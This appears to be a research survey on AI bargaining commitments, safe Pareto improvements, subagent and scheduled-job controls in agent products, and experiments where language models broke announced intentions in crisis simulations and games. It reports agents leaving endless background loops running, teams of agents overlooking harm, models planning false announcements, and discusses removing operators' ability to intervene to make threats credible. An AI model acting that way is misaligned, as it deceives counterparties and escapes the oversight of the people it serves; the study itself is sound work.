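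Making the programs readable does not remove the problem if both sides must submit them at the same time. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants choose a meeting time. If they choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get 0. If they choose the same slot, their users get the following payoffs.

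| | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose each assistant expects the other to submit a program that insists on its own user's favourite slot but gives in to any program that always insists. Each assistant's best reply is to submit a program that always insists. If both do this, one program insists on slot 1 and the other on slot 2, and the meeting never happens. Each program can read the other's code, but neither has an instruction to give in.

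### Refusing often enough to make a demand unprofitable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and decision theory, objected that commitment races occur only between agents that act foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. Suppose two agents have 10 to divide, and one demands 6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if refused. Yudkowsky would regard 5 as fair and accept the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demanding agent would then get slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 on average, so it would gain nothing from the demand, however early it had committed.

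In the example with a resource of 100, the system that faces a lock would accept 40 with a probability slightly below 5/6. If refusing also led to a conflict in which each side lost 100, it could accept with a probability slightly below 15/16, because at exactly 15/16 the other system's expected payoff from locking is 60 × 15/16 − 100 × 1/16 = 50. If the other system knows this probability in advance, it has no reason to lock.

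The policy lowers the responder's earnings if the other system has locked anyway. The responder would earn 40 by accepting every time, but averages about 33 by accepting five times in six, or about 31 in the version with the costly conflict. But the policy makes honest disagreements about fairness less damaging. If one system believes 60 is its fair share and the other will refuse that demand only one time in six, they will usually still reach a deal.

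Kokotajlo agreed with much of this but replied that Yudkowsky's responder is not a consequentialist in the relevant sense, because it sometimes turns down 40 and gets nothing even when refusing can no longer change the demand. He worried that people may build AI systems that are consequentialists. Standard accounts of rational choice recommend accepting the 40, and an AI might adopt that reasoning and make lasting commitments before it learned anything better. He still expected most advanced AI systems to handle such situations more competently than people do.

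Another reply was that refusing unfair demands deters only opponents who adjust to the policy. An opponent might reason that compromising would reduce its bargaining power, and resolve to punish anyone whose idea of a fair share differs from its own. Both sides would then hold firm, each trying to make the other give in. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently capable agents would not play in a way that rewards the more stubborn side, and would refuse unfair offers from anyone who did. But the agent that refuses also loses the deal, and it is unclear why all capable agents would settle on compatible ideas of fairness. No one has shown how to extend the reasoning from this simple game to a general theory of choice.

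A 1984 story by the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how a policy of refusal can fail even when it is sensible to adopt. Two people share a desert island. One has a bomb and always carries out threats, which lets him force the other to work. The victim escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since there is no point in threatening such a person. Then the bomb's owner briefly forgets this and threatens to blow up the island over a coconut. The victim ignores the threat, and both die.

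### Making the conflict harmless

The two sides could agree in advance to make any conflict over incompatible demands less harmful, instead of trying to prevent such demands. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves nobody worse off, whatever their original strategies were. The parties therefore don't have to agree on what division is fair or how likely conflict is.

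*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament appoints a delegate to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send the army or only the country's leader. Left to themselves, both delegates will send the army, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one, for a payoff of 5 to the armed country and −5 to the unarmed one. If both delegates send armies and demand the desert, a devastating war follows.

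The parliaments can instead tell their delegates to send only leaders and to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were as bad as a war.

| | Default: armies | New instructions: leaders only |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries demand the desert | −3 each | 1 each (but the delegates treat it as −3) |
| Only one demands it | 2 for that country, 0 for the other | The same |
| Neither demands it | 1 each | 1 each |

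The delegates now face the same choice as before with the options renamed, so they should make the same demands. The only difference is that conflicting demands no longer lead to war. Each country's instruction must apply only if the other country gives the same one, because otherwise a country that kept its army could invade.

The countries mislead their delegates about the harmless clash because, if the delegates knew its true value, each would always demand the desert and each country would get 1. If Bobbesia's delegate would have backed down by default, Aliceland would have got 2, so it would reject the change. Telling the delegates to treat the clash as a war preserves any bargaining advantage that either country had.

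Oesterheld and Conitzer have to assume that delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Without the new instructions, if each delegate demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the symmetric equilibrium, war would break out one time in 16. In that case, the new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments can tell that the new instructions won't leave either country worse off even if they don't know these odds.

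The two sides may still disagree about which improvement to adopt. Suppose the delegates had another peaceful option under which Aliceland got the desert whenever both demanded it. Aliceland would prefer that version, and Bobbesia would prefer the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem and acknowledge that it is difficult. They suggest a country could accept whichever version the other insists on, as long as no further safe improvement is possible, since every such version prevents the war.

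The example also requires delegates who will treat a harmless outcome as a disaster. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) avoid this requirement in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* by changing the players' real payoffs. The players commit to how they will act for each combination of symbolic moves, then choose between those moves. They may also agree to pay each other, destroy some of their own winnings, or sell an outsider a contract that depends on the result. If outsiders will buy such contracts, safe improvements exist in almost every game except those in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

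Such a contract would work for the two systems that each lock 20% of the time. They could agree that if both lock, an outsider gets the whole resource, which would otherwise go to waste. Since this should happen 4% of the time, the right to the resource is worth 4 to the outsider, who pays each system 2 in advance. Each system is now better off by 2 in every outcome, so neither has a reason to change how often it locks. They average 50 each instead of 48. The outsider has to trust them not to take the money and then secretly agree never to lock at the same time.

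All of these agreements rely on commitments, which the other side may not be able to check in time. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements based on commitments that others can verify only afterwards.

### Goals meant to attract threats

A single agent can attempt something similar by adopting a surrogate goal, a new goal added so that others will threaten it instead of what the agent really values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017. Baumann's post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, compares the new goal to a "honeypot".

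For example, suppose B can threaten to destroy A's factory unless A pays 10. Carrying out the threat would cost A 100 and B 5. Before receiving any threats, A adopts the goal of protecting a particular platinum sphere, and treats threats against the sphere as seriously as threats against the factory. If destroying the sphere would cost B slightly less than 5, B will prefer to threaten the sphere, because A is just as likely to pay. If A refuses and B carries out the threat, A loses the sphere but keeps the factory. A's new goal therefore makes the worst outcome nearly harmless without giving either side much more bargaining power.

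A only needs to adopt a policy of conceding to threats against the sphere as often as it would to equally credible threats against the factory, without changing its values in general. But B has to believe that A will follow this policy. DiGiovanni suggests that if B has doubts, A could make the new threat noticeably easier for B to carry out, to compensate for the risk. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies private information as another obstacle, since the two sides may not know how attractive each kind of threat is to the one making it.

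### Programs that renegotiate

A renegotiation program keeps a system's demands unchanged and adds a fallback for when they fail. In the version by DiGiovanni and colleagues, the program first checks whether the other side's program can also renegotiate. If it can't, the program follows its original strategy. Otherwise, it works out what would happen if both programs followed their original strategies. If the result would be wasteful, each program proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both sides. They switch to the proposed outcome if the proposals match, and otherwise keep to their original strategies.

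The two scheduling assistants could both submit programs of this kind. One program would still demand slot 1 and the other slot 2, but if they detected that there would be no meeting, both could propose slot 3, which gives each user 1 instead of 0.

DiGiovanni describes a case in which two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share whatever happens. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but if these fail, both propose to fight for control without doomsday devices. This outcome is still terrible, but it is better for both than the doomsday device being triggered. The systems could also agree to simulate a war and honour the result. Similarly, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024)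 suggests that two parties could replace a war over territory with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as the war would.

Renegotiation fails if the two sides propose different fallbacks, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes. Assistant 1 could accept any outcome that is better than no meeting and gives user 2 at most 1. If assistant 2 applies the same rule with the users swapped, the best outcome acceptable to both is slot 3. If assistant 2 also accepts slot 1, assistant 1 can still get the full 3 for its user. Each program's set can also depend on the other's, so a program need not offer slot 3 when doing so would displace a better outcome.

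Under some assumptions, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player does at least as well with a program of this kind as without one. If everyone uses one, each player gets at least their worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, which are those where nobody can gain without someone else losing. That minimum is 1 in the scheduling game. In the conflict example, it is 0 if the 100 can be divided in any way, including giving all of it to one side. The programs would therefore avoid the damage of 100 to each side, but they might still waste the resource.

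The guarantee stops there because assistant 2 might refuse to concede slot 1 if assistant 1 also accepted outcomes that gave user 2 more than 1, and hold out for one of those instead. Assistant 2 has no such reason to hold out if assistant 1 accepts only outcomes that are no better for user 2 than conceding slot 1.

### When each side would agree

An agreement that leaves everyone better off may still fail if one side thinks it can do better by refusing, or fears that agreeing will weaken its position. Macé and colleagues' result assumes that the two sides commit independently, that each knows the other's commitments are credible, and that neither believes the other will bargain harder in response to an offer to renegotiate. They called the last assumption "mild" in 2024, but "arguably strong" by July 2026.

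The argument for the assumption is that one side can offer its fallback only to opponents who don't bargain harder against it. An opponent who bargains harder then loses the fallback that made doing so attractive. But as DiGiovanni acknowledges, the published program offers the fallback unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, though nobody has yet confirmed it formally. An opponent might also base its demands on something as crude as whether the other side uses these programs, and bargain harder against everyone who does.

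Each side must also be able to check what the other would have done in circumstances that never arose. Otherwise, it can't tell whether the other raised its demands because a fallback was available. A side may be able to find this out by reading a program, but doing so is much harder with an AI system that decides case by case.

The fallback may also encourage both sides to take more risks. In the costly conflict, each system locks one time in 15 and averages 49.3. Suppose they agree to abandon the resource without fighting if both lock, so that each gets 0 instead of −100. If they still lock one time in 15, their average rises to 49.8. But the fallback makes locking worthwhile for any p below 0.2, as in the first example. If both then lock 20% of the time, they average 48 each, less than without the agreement.

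DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that might rule this out. "Participation independence" requires a system to make the same demands as it would have if the other had not taken part in the agreement. "Foreknowledge independence" requires it to make the same demands as it would have if it had known beforehand that the other would not take part. The systems that lock 20% of the time can meet the first condition, because they choose without seeing whether the other has taken part. They fail the second, because they would have locked less often if they had known there would be no fallback. Researchers have not settled which condition is necessary.

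The case for using delegates also has a gap, because showing that new instructions are safer than the default does not show that they are better than every other instruction. Aliceland, for example, might prefer to order its delegate to demand the desert whatever happens. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to avoid this problem by showing that players can add renegotiation to any strategy they might choose, but this argument again depends on the assumptions about beliefs.

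Surrogate goals arguably work only if a system adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments, because a system that no longer has much to lose from threats may make bolder demands. A system that has already locked in a crude demand may also be unable to add a fallback. DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special effort, but worries that early systems or their developers will rule them out by mistake. For instance, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which is usually a sensible precaution. But if a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human.

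## Subagents and scheduled jobs in deployed agent systems

In those examples, nobody can recall a successor once it has a demand to enforce. In today's agent products, a parent agent can usually stop its subagent or send it new instructions within seconds. How firmly a subagent or scheduled job binds its maker depends on details such as what information it has, when it ends and whether anyone is watching it.

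### What a subagent knows and what it can do

A subagent in Claude Code starts with a new conversation. According to Anthropic, it works from the parent's message describing the task, its own standing instructions and usually the project's shared instruction files. It doesn't see what the user told the parent or what the parent has read. The exception is a "fork", which starts with a copy of the parent's whole conversation. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, works in much the same way. Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation* gives "Fix the error" as an example of a bad instruction, because the subagent has no information about which error the parent means.

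In the used-machine sale, suppose the user has told the seller's agent that they would take $450 rather than lose the buyer. The agent starts a subagent and tells it to reject any price below $460, but doesn't pass on what the user said. The subagent has no reason to think the rule is a mistake, so it is more likely to follow it than a fork, which would know the user's preference and might accept $450. Missing context can make a subagent more rigid even if no one planned it.

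Subagents inherit more of their parent's tools than of its context, so a subagent may be able to do nearly everything its parent can while having much less information about what the user wants. A Claude Code subagent inherits most of its parent's tools, and if the parent can act without asking the user's permission, so can the subagent. In OpenAI's Agents API, a service for developers, subagents get the parent's connected external tools and the credentials for using them, and they can work on the same files.

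A subagent also has fewer ways to find out what the user wants. Claude Code removes the tool for asking the user questions from every ordinary subagent, although a subagent can usually message its parent or raise a problem in its final report. If an action needs the user's permission, the request still reaches the user. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, when an action in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, needs new approval and nobody is there to give it, the action fails and the parent receives the error.

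When a subagent finishes, the parent normally receives only its final report. In the sale, the parent might learn that there was no deal but not that the buyer had offered $455. The user can check the full transcript of each subagent's work, which Claude Code keeps for 30 days by default. Developers who use the Agents API can see when an agent creates, messages or interrupts a subagent, and can look up each subagent's history, though the live record may omit what the agents told each other. The buyer's agent can't see these records, so it can't observe the commitment unless the seller shares them.

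### Who can stop a subagent

The products differ more in their limits than in who has control. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running personal AI agents, is the most permissive about time because it lets a subagent run indefinitely unless someone sets a limit.

| Product | Default limits | Ways to stop or redirect a running subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 20 at once, up to three layers deep | The parent or the user can stop it or send new instructions |
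| OpenAI's Agents API | 6 at once | The main agent can message or interrupt it |
| Codex (May 2026) | 6 at once, one layer deep, 30 minutes for each worker in a batch job | The user can ask Codex to stop or redirect it |
| Hermes Agent | 10 at once | The user can stop all background subagents with one command |
| OpenClaw | No time limit | The user can list subagents and stop them |

A subagent is a weak commitment if its parent can redirect it, just as a script is if the seller's agent can remove it. Claude Code subagents treat messages from the parent as normal instructions, including messages that change their direction mid-task. The parent can also stop a subagent and later resume it with its memory intact.

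The parent can't lift every restriction on a subagent. In Claude Code, no message from another agent can change a subagent's permissions or count as the user's approval. If the user stops a subagent, the parent can't restart it by sending it a message. Users can also attach a script that checks each action before the subagent takes it. Anthropic's example script blocks any database command that would change data, in case the subagent ignores an instruction not to make changes.

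A similar script could block the subagent from accepting any price below $460. A language model would still handle the conversation, but no argument from the buyer could lower that limit. The script would bind the parent only if the parent couldn't edit it, and an agent with permission to change files often can. The firmest restrictions in these products are therefore ones that a user or an organisation imposes on the parent, and a parent would probably need their help to bind itself.

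### Scheduled jobs and background processes

A Claude Code session can hold up to 50 scheduled prompts. A repeating prompt runs one last time seven days after its creation and then deletes itself. Anthropic says this limits how long a forgotten loop can run. Scheduled prompts normally stop when the user closes the terminal, but most come back if the user resumes the session before they expire. The user can ask Claude to cancel a prompt, or turn off the scheduler. Jobs that need to last longer can run on Anthropic's servers.

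These repeated prompts bind an agent very little, because the model rereads the prompt each time, along with the conversation. An agent that rejected $450 on Monday might accept it on Thursday. A job that starts a new conversation each time is somewhat more rigid, since the model may see only the saved prompt. Codex has both kinds of job, called automations, and can create and change them when a user asks. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, they run unattended and without asking for approval where the organisation's policy allows this. OpenAI recommends that the prompt for a repeating check explain when to stop, so the model judges when to end the check.

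A background process is a program that keeps running while the agent does other things. If it applies a fixed rule, it can bind more firmly than a scheduled prompt for as long as it runs. Hermes Agent limits this by ending a subagent's background processes when the subagent finishes. To keep one running, the subagent must hand it over to the parent with a sentence explaining its purpose. Hermes also tells the parent directly which processes it has ended, so the parent doesn't have to trust a subagent's claim that something is still running. (The opposite mismatch also occurs, when an agent promises to check back later but schedules nothing.)

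These limits cover only what an agent starts through the product's own tools. An agent with full access to a server can usually add a job to the operating system's scheduler, where it stays until someone removes it. Cancelling a job doesn't reverse what it has already done, such as rejecting a buyer's last offer overnight. After a crash, Hermes records an interrupted subagent's outcome as unknown because it can't determine whether the subagent's actions in the outside world took effect.

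### Short requests that became permanent processes

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave AI agents running on OpenClaw their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to Discord, and let twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to cause trouble. In one case study, a researcher who didn't own the agents tried four times to draw two of them, Ash and Flux, into endless loops. Both agents used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

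The researcher first asked Ash to keep checking for recently changed files until nothing had changed, but Ash stopped after about three minutes. The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor whether that file became out of date, so that each check would change the file being monitored. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it, and announced "Setup Complete!" Both scripts were loops with no stopping condition.

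The researcher asked what would happen with ten files instead of one. Ash correctly listed problems such as wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later. But it left its own two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of another copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with that copy's. Ash worked out the mistake but didn't step in, and Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes. Finally, the researcher asked each agent to respond to the other's posts with its thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (units of text that a model processes), and designed a protocol for coordinating with each other. Flux also created a scheduled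 job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

The requests partly explain this, because the researcher designed them to cause loops. Neither the monitoring task nor the exchange of messages had a stated end, so an agent that kept going was arguably following instructions. Shapira and colleagues also found that their agents very rarely set up autonomous work unless told to, and that software faults often stopped scheduled jobs from running. The case shows that an agent can turn a casual request into a lasting process and recognise the drawbacks without acting on them, but not how often this happens.

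### Telling neglect from commitment

Ash's scripts kept running because nobody stopped them, although stopping them would have been easy, so they were neglected processes rather than commitments. There was also no rival deciding how to respond to them, and Ash gained nothing from their continuing to run.

To a buyer's agent, a script that a seller's agent has forgotten looks the same as one it left running deliberately, until someone points out that the script is about to lose the sale. A careless seller's agent would then have no reason to keep the script, whereas one that had bound itself deliberately would have set up the script to keep running even then, and might have given up its own access to it beforehand.

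Ash's case doesn't show how an agent would respond to such a prompt. The researcher asked about a hypothetical larger task and didn't tell Ash to stop the scripts, so Ash had no request to refuse. Ash didn't act on a problem it had just described, which looks like poor follow-through. It also offered to build more scripts like them, which suggests that it saw the scripts as a service to the user.

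Delegation would be stronger evidence of strategy if, for example, the agent installed a rule just before a rival had to decide, removed its own ability to edit the rule, or produced proof of the rule after the rival's alternatives had expired. An agent that starts a process, reports success and moves on has done none of these things.

### Whether a team keeps a single agent's restraint

A parent agent might also get a tougher delegate than it intended if it loses caution when dividing up the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether groups of AI agents act as safely as a single agent built on the same model. It used five of Anthropic's Claude models, all older than its latest. In the basic team, a project manager split the project into eight parts and gave one to each of eight programmers, who couldn't message each other.

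One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average.

The two goals were incompatible. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases meant treating at least 27 people, which would cost $1,445 per patient even with no false alarms. The $1,000 limit allowed only 14 treatments, enough to catch half the cases at best. The agents knew both goals and had to choose a compromise.

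The second task was to build a news recommender that picks 50 articles with at most 5% misinformation and at least 5 million views in total. These goals also conflicted. The 50 most viewed articles had only about 4.3 million views in total, and 72% of them were misinformation.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. The table shows how many percentage points the basic team fell below a single agent, in either the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

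| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | About 5 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Someone who tested only the single agent, or a team on only one task, could not have predicted this.

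A third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, also produced a clear gap for Opus 4.1. Opus 4.7 showed some gaps, and the other models showed smaller ones. Another Claude model graded the proposals for ethics, so these scores depend more on a model's judgement than the programming scores do.

### Why the teams were less careful

The main explanation was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. A programmer agent that had finished its part of the sepsis software might never run the whole system on patient data. If it did and found that the system missed sick patients, it might ignore the problem because the fault lay in another agent's part.

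To test this, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete system, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Across the five models, a single agent caught about 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than the team. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

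This is good evidence for their explanation but doesn't prove it. The model reading the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Having the programmers review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to focus on safety. A group chat helped the sepsis teams somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system didn't close the gap either. Putting one programmer in charge of safety, with the power to change any file, worked better, though the results varied by model.

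The most reliable solution combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work. This combination brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent. On the news task, it brought every model within a few points of that level except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. The document on its own barely changed how often agents tested the system or noticed harm. Srinivasan and colleagues think it made each agent more cautious within its own part.

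A similar division of work could produce friendly messages and inflexible actions in a negotiation without any intention to deceive. Suppose the seller's agent has one subagent write to the buyer and another answer price offers. The first has instructions to be welcoming, and the second to reject anything below $460. Each does its job well, but neither checks whether the sale is about to fail. Nobody has tested this, but the programmers in the sepsis teams kept to their own parts in a similar way.

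The remedy would also weaken any commitment. A safety lead who can change any file could lower the price in the rule when the sale was in danger, so a buyer who knew about the lead would have a reason to hold out. A negotiator who wants a credible threat therefore has to remove the power to step in that an operator needs to keep subagents behaving responsibly.

Srinivasan and colleagues' agents never faced that choice. They worked towards shared goals in a team the researchers had designed, with no opponent to influence. Ash and Flux were not bargaining with anyone either. None of these agents had anything to gain by making its delegation hard to undo, so the results can't show whether an agent would do this if it helped the agent win a negotiation.

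## Stated intentions and actual moves in simulated crises and games

An agent can gain by misleading its opponent. In several 2026 experiments, researchers put language models in simulated crises and simple games and compared what each model announced with what it then did.

### A signal and an action on every turn

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced all three.

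On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then publicly signaled what it intended to do and separately chose an action. The options ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and ground attacks, to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number from −95 to 1,000, which the models couldn't see, and counted an action as matching its signal if their numbers were within 50 points.

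| Model | Action matched the signal | Action was more aggressive | Action was less aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude and GPT-5.2 acted as they had signalled about equally often. When they didn't, Claude usually went further than it had signalled, while GPT-5.2 usually didn't go as far.

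How often Claude's actions matched its signals also depended on the stakes. At levels below 200, which include everything up to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, they matched 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, Claude went further than it had signalled 70% of the time, and above 500, 60% of the time. In one game it signalled that it would move tactical weapons forward, then targeted the other side's major cities and demanded surrender.

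Payne interprets the pattern as Claude building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later, but the counting method may explain part of it. Most conventional options are 10 points apart, so a model could signal a border incursion (50), order strikes deep inside the other country (90) and still count as honest. Nuclear options are 50 to 150 points apart, so a single step beyond the signal counts as a mismatch. Payne also seems to have sorted the turns by action, which puts a mild signal followed by a harsh action in the high-stakes group and the reverse in the low-stakes group. The reported percentages suggest that only about a quarter of Claude's turns were above 200, so the high-stakes figures rest on a few dozen turns.

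It is also unclear how deliberate the mismatches were. In the passage Payne quotes as Claude acknowledging the strategy, Claude explains why it is going further than it expects its opponent to go, not why it is going further than it had signalled. GPT-5.2, as Claude's opponent, attributed Claude's behaviour to poor self-control.

The design may have encouraged mismatches between signals and actions. It asked models for the two separately, which suggests that they can differ, and Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as cunning and unpredictable. The games therefore show that models can act more harshly than they speak, but they don't show how often models would do so without such cues.

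It is also unclear what a misleading signal could achieve. According to Payne's description of the procedure, a rival saw each signal only on the next turn, together with the action, although another passage describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn. If the rival saw both together, a mild signal could not make it less prepared for the action, and could only affect what it expected later.

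The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The other side backed down on the next turn after only 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to act on them. Under Schelling's theory, such threats should be weak, because the model could still choose not to carry them out.

### Deadlines and a sudden strike

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. With a deadline, its average action rose from 78 to 200 on Payne's scale, while the averages for Claude and Gemini barely changed. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

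Time pressure may not be the whole explanation, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, Payne told the models that whichever side struck first would probably survive, while the side that hesitated faced annihilation. In another, defeat meant the destruction of their political system.

In a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat (350) on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional assault (80). Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would again stay below the nuclear threshold, because its actions had often fallen short of its signals. On turn 19, one turn before the deadline, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes (725). A simulated accident then escalated the strikes to all-out nuclear war. Payne had set the chance of such an accident at 5% to 15% at nuclear levels.

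Payne describes this as a model exploiting its reputation for restraint. But GPT-5.2 had also signalled 725 on that turn, so its signal matched its choice. In its earlier mismatches, GPT-5.2 had threatened more than it did, which is the opposite of the mismatch in the used-machine sale.

In the reasoning Payne quotes, GPT-5.2 mentions the approaching deadline, its losing position and a nuclear attack it expected from Gemini, but not its reputation. Its record of restraint probably helped make the strike a surprise, but there is little evidence that it built that record for this purpose, and Payne leaves the question open.

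GPT-5.2 chose 725 on turn 19, but Payne lists its action as 1,000, the result of the accident. Accidents may therefore explain some of the other mismatches, although they were too rare to explain most of Claude's.

### Breaking announcements that researchers assigned

Simpler games make it easier to see who gains from a broken announcement. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six games in which each player announces a move and then makes one. The announcements are cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that don't directly affect payoffs or bind anyone.

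In one of the games, diners split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 to a diner and costs 8, and the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. With five diners, each gets 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. If only one diner orders the expensive dish, that diner gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8 each. Each diner does better by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others order, so a selfish diner would like the others to order the cheap dish but has no reason to order it too.

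Shi and colleagues tested nine models on every distinct combination of announcements, in groups of three to five players. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. The rate was between 54% and 68% for eight of the models and 29% for the ninth, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3. When a model could gain without hurting the group, it did so 72.9% of the time on average, compared with 38.4% when its gain came at the group's expense.

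However, the researchers supplied these announcements instead of having the models make them. They told each model what it and the others had supposedly announced, then asked for its move. This let them give every model the same choices, but it makes the word "promise" misleading.

Suppose a player ignores its assigned announcement and makes whatever move has the highest payoff given what the others have announced. It will break its announcement half the time in the three games with two options, and five times in six in the three games with six options. The average is 66.7%, exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. A model could get this score by ignoring one line of its prompt, without intending to deceive.

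The models' explanations support this reading. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the explanations for 20,428 broken announcements. For most models, it rated the majority of explanations as showing little or no awareness that the model had broken its announcement.

### Breaking announcements of their own

Shi and colleagues expected that models willing to break assigned announcements would also break their own. In a companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote the announcements themselves. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, announced a move, saw all the announcements and then chose its actual move. Afterwards, it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

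The table shows how often models broke their announcements when all five players were copies of the same model. The first figure is the average over ten rounds, and the figures in brackets are for the first and last rounds.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 96.7% (90, 92) | 26.7% (100, 21) | 98.4% (96, 98) |
| Going to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3% (46, 43) | 36.6% (39, 27) | 98.6% (100, 99) |
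| Fishing in a lake that collapses if the total catch is too high | 74.2% (86, 71) | 53.8% (95, 41) | 10.1% (31, 7) |
| Volunteering, where everyone loses if nobody does it | 29.2% (10, 33) | 61.9% (60, 58) | 65.7% (98, 70) |
| Paying into a shared pool | 25.5% (97, 5) | 19.8% (100, 8) | 87.6% (89, 90) |
| A joint project that rewards only the lowest effort | 15.3% (57, 11) | 0% (0, 0) | 25.0% (72, 10) |

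No model was consistently honest or dishonest. The rates also obscure large differences in behaviour. In the restaurant game, GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish, the cooperative choice, but ordered the expensive one. Llama did the reverse, and its players earned about 3 each because nearly all of them ordered the cheap dish. Claude became more honest without becoming more cooperative. It broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second, because it kept ordering the expensive dish and began to announce it.

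Most of GPT-5.2's false announcements in this game appear to have been planned, since its private plan already named one dish to announce and another to order. The planning prompt asked separately what the model would do and what it would say, which may have suggested the idea, as in Payne's games. In the volunteering game, by contrast, GPT-5.2's plans predicted fewer than 5% of its broken announcements. The private plans are only text that the models produced, and may not reflect what led to their choices.

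GPT-5.2 gained nothing from false announcements when it played against copies of itself. All five players ordered the expensive dish in every round and earned 2, and they rated their trust in each other close to the minimum. False announcements were profitable when another player believed them. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when others announced it, and a single Llama among four Claudes earned an average of 0.02 per round, while each Claude earned 2.62. The Llama was already behind in the first round and did no better in the next nine. A single Claude among four Llamas earned 5.99, about 4 more than each Llama.

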